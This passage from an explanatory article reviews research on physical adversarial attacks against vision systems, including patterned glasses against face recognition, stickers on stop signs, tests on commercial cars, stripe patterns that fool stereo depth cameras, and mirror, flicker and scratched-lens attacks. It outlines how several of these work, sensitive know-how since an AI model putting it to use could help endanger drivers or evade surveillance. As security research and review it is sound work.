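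An attack that works under more conditions generally requires a larger, more visible change. The network that the turtle fooled was the one the attackers had used to design it, so the experiment doesn't show that the turtle would fool a product.

### Glasses, patches and stickers

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues attacked face recognition in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016). They knew the networks' weights. They printed patterned spectacle frames, fixed them to real glasses and photographed three wearers indoors under steady lighting. The networks failed to recognise each wearer in at least 80% of the photographs. Passing as a chosen person was less reliable, with success rates from 16% to 100% depending on the wearer and the target. In the best-known case, a man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of photographs.

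The frames worked only for a particular wearer. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) designed a sticker for use in any scene. They applied EOT across many photographs, positions, sizes and angles, and did not try to hide the change. In their main demonstration, a network classified a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% probability. With the sticker beside the banana, the network's output was "toaster" with 99% probability.

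Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A small research network classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in all photographs taken in stationary tests at various distances and angles, and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. The attackers again knew the network's weights. They also cropped the images to the sign, so the network did not have to locate it in a street scene.

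### Stickers against commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial car in real driving. A larger test gave much weaker results. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to make signs disappear from the displays of four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They tested stop signs and 25 mph signs with stickers made by three published methods: RP2, from Eykholt's group, and the later SIB and FTE. Because the cars' software was secret, they designed the stickers against two public detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars.

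The researchers drove each car past the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons, and ran every test three times. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, method and detector, 28 never hid the sign. The other two, which both involved the stop sign and the same car model, hid it every time. The success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests on research models.

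Faulty reimplementation is an unlikely explanation. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three attacks because the original code wasn't public, but on research models their versions worked about as well as the originals, or better.

They suggest that the cars' memory for signs is a major reason. In a separate test, they showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still responded as if the sign were there. Because such a car remembers a sign after a single brief detection, a sticker has to hide the sign throughout the approach, while a fake sign has to be detected only once.

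Suppose the approach consists of m short stretches of road, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and an attack succeeds on stretch j with probability fⱼ. If the stretches are independent, the chances of success are

hiding a real sign: f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

showing a fake sign: 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − f_m).

If an attack has a 50% chance of working on each of five stretches, hiding a sign succeeds 3.1% of the time because it must work on all five, while showing a fake sign succeeds 96.9% of the time because it needs to work on only one. Wang and colleagues applied this idea to measurements of stop signs at distances up to 30 metres. The table also includes their results on the cars.

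| Hiding attack | Combinations that worked on cars | Frames in which a known research detector missed the sign | Estimated success if the detector had a memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Like video frames, neighbouring stretches are not really independent, so the formula may underestimate hiding attacks. This hardly affects the conclusion for FTE, which hid the sign in only 3.1% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, so a car would have plenty of chances to detect it.

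Memory can't explain all the failed attacks on the real cars, because the one model without it resisted all six attacks tried on it. The only model that any attack fooled did have a memory. Poor transfer to the cars' detectors is probably another cause. The slow driving may also have helped the cars resist, since covering 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph but only 4.5 seconds at 25 mph.

The low success rate is weak evidence about fake signs, because Wang and colleagues didn't test them on the cars. For SIB, they estimate that transferred attacks would succeed 64.2% of the time at showing a fake sign and 12.4% of the time at hiding a real one. They also left out attacks that change one sign into another, which were the subject of the 2019 test.

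### Why stripes confuse stereo cameras

Some vehicles and robots judge distance with two cameras side by side. The software finds the same point in both images and measures its disparity, the number of pixels by which it shifts from one image to the other. The distance is

Z = fB/d,

where f is the cameras' focal length in pixels, B is the gap between them and d is the disparity. Suppose f is 1,000 pixels and B is 0.3 metres, a gap that *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes as common on autonomous vehicles. An object 10 metres away then has a disparity of 30 pixels.

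If the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20, 30 and 40 pixels all line up equally well. These shifts correspond to distances of 15, 10 and 7.5 metres, and the software can't tell which is right from the stripes alone. It has to rely on the edges of the object and its surroundings.

A team led by Sara Rampazzi tested several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models for this weakness and found it in all of them, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). In a driving test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The pattern made an autonomous vehicle's perception system underestimate the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The pattern could also make an obstacle seem further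 away.

The announcement shows that the attack can work but gives no success rates. Conventional algorithms fail too, which is strong evidence that the problem isn't specific to neural networks, and ordinary fences can have the same effect without an attacker. Rampazzi's team therefore changed how the software handles repeated patterns instead of training it on more examples. Their fix for conventional algorithms recognises the repetition and stops the software from choosing a wrong match.

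Xing and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, found that a simple repeated pattern on a small patch hardly changed the estimated distance, which was 7.1 metres for a true distance of 7. They had to optimise the pattern's structure, including its intervals. The resulting patches fooled two leading stereo networks and a commercial depth camera, the Intel RealSense.

### Attacks with light and lenses

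An attacker can also change the light that reaches the camera without touching the object. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys many such attacks, along with others that use physical objects.

| What the attacker uses | Effect |
|---|---|
| A round mirror that reflects sunlight onto a sign | A 30 km/h limit reads as 80 km/h |
| Rapidly flickering LEDs (GhostStripe) | Stripes on the sign that the camera records but people can't see |
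| Patches that reflect headlights | A sign that looks normal by day but misleads the system at night |
| An electronic display showing a fake pedestrian or speed limit | Emergency braking or speeding |
| A patch that looks like dirt on the road | Lane-centring software steers to the left |

GhostStripe works because many cameras record an image row by row. A light that flickers fast enough looks steady to a person but brightens some rows and not others.

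Scratching a camera's cover requires physical access but no power or timing. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes scratches that turn bright light into streaks. When the researchers scratched the cover over only one lens of a commercial stereo camera, it measured a surface 21 metres away as about 2 metres away. Removing the glare with software reduced the error but risked erasing real parts of the scene, and general image enhancement sometimes made the error worse. Adversarial training also failed once the attackers redesigned the scratch for the new model. The researchers conclude that a defence probably has to inspect the lens.

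Other kinds of sensor make attacks harder. *DoubleStar* (2021) creates false depth by shining light into stereo cameras. The attack requires no knowledge of the software, but may fail on vehicles that also use radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack that still fooled several systems combining cameras and lidar, by feeding the lidar false signals consistent with the camera's view.

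Drones that follow people have a related weakness. *FlyTrap* (2025) uses an umbrella with an optimised pattern to draw a tracking drone towards the person holding it. In real-world tests, drones came close enough to be captured or to crash. The attack has to keep working as the drone moves, because each movement changes the next image.

### Evidence from real attackers

Researchers have carried out these attacks, sometimes on products, but there is much less evidence that criminals use them. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), by Apruzzese and colleagues, argues that criminals generally use simpler methods. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese's group could not identify a real attacker who had used gradients to craft adversarial examples. The phishing pages with cropped and blurred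 images, described earlier, came from the same research.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites this work for the lack of evidence in network intrusion detection, where software looks for hostile traffic. It gives several reasons: attackers don't have the detector's weights, they usually can't send it test queries, and they can't change one feature of network traffic without affecting others. The first also applies to cars, but the second is weaker because anyone can buy or rent a car and test stickers on it in private, as Wang and colleagues did.

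*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker who doesn't compute gradients could still use random search, as Square Attack does on images.

The best-documented crimes use methods other than adversarial perturbations. MITRE's catalogue includes a fraud in China in which two people got past a tax system's face recognition and collected about $77 million through fake invoices. They turned photographs into moving videos and used modified phones to feed these to the system in place of live camera footage. The system recognised the face in the video correctly but accepted the video as a live person, so they didn't need a perturbation.

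Physical adversarial examples would be harder to trace. If a car misses a stop sign because of a sticker, investigators may see only an ordinary recognition error and a vandalised sign. The lack of known cases therefore suggests that such attacks are uncommon, but it is weaker evidence that nobody has tried one.

Physical adversarial examples are likely to appear on number plates, because drivers have an obvious motive and can test a design repeatedly. Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras* (2025) reports on one such sticker and warns that using it in Florida could lead to jail. The report is evidence that the idea has spread beyond research, but it doesn't document a crime in which someone used the sticker to avoid detection.
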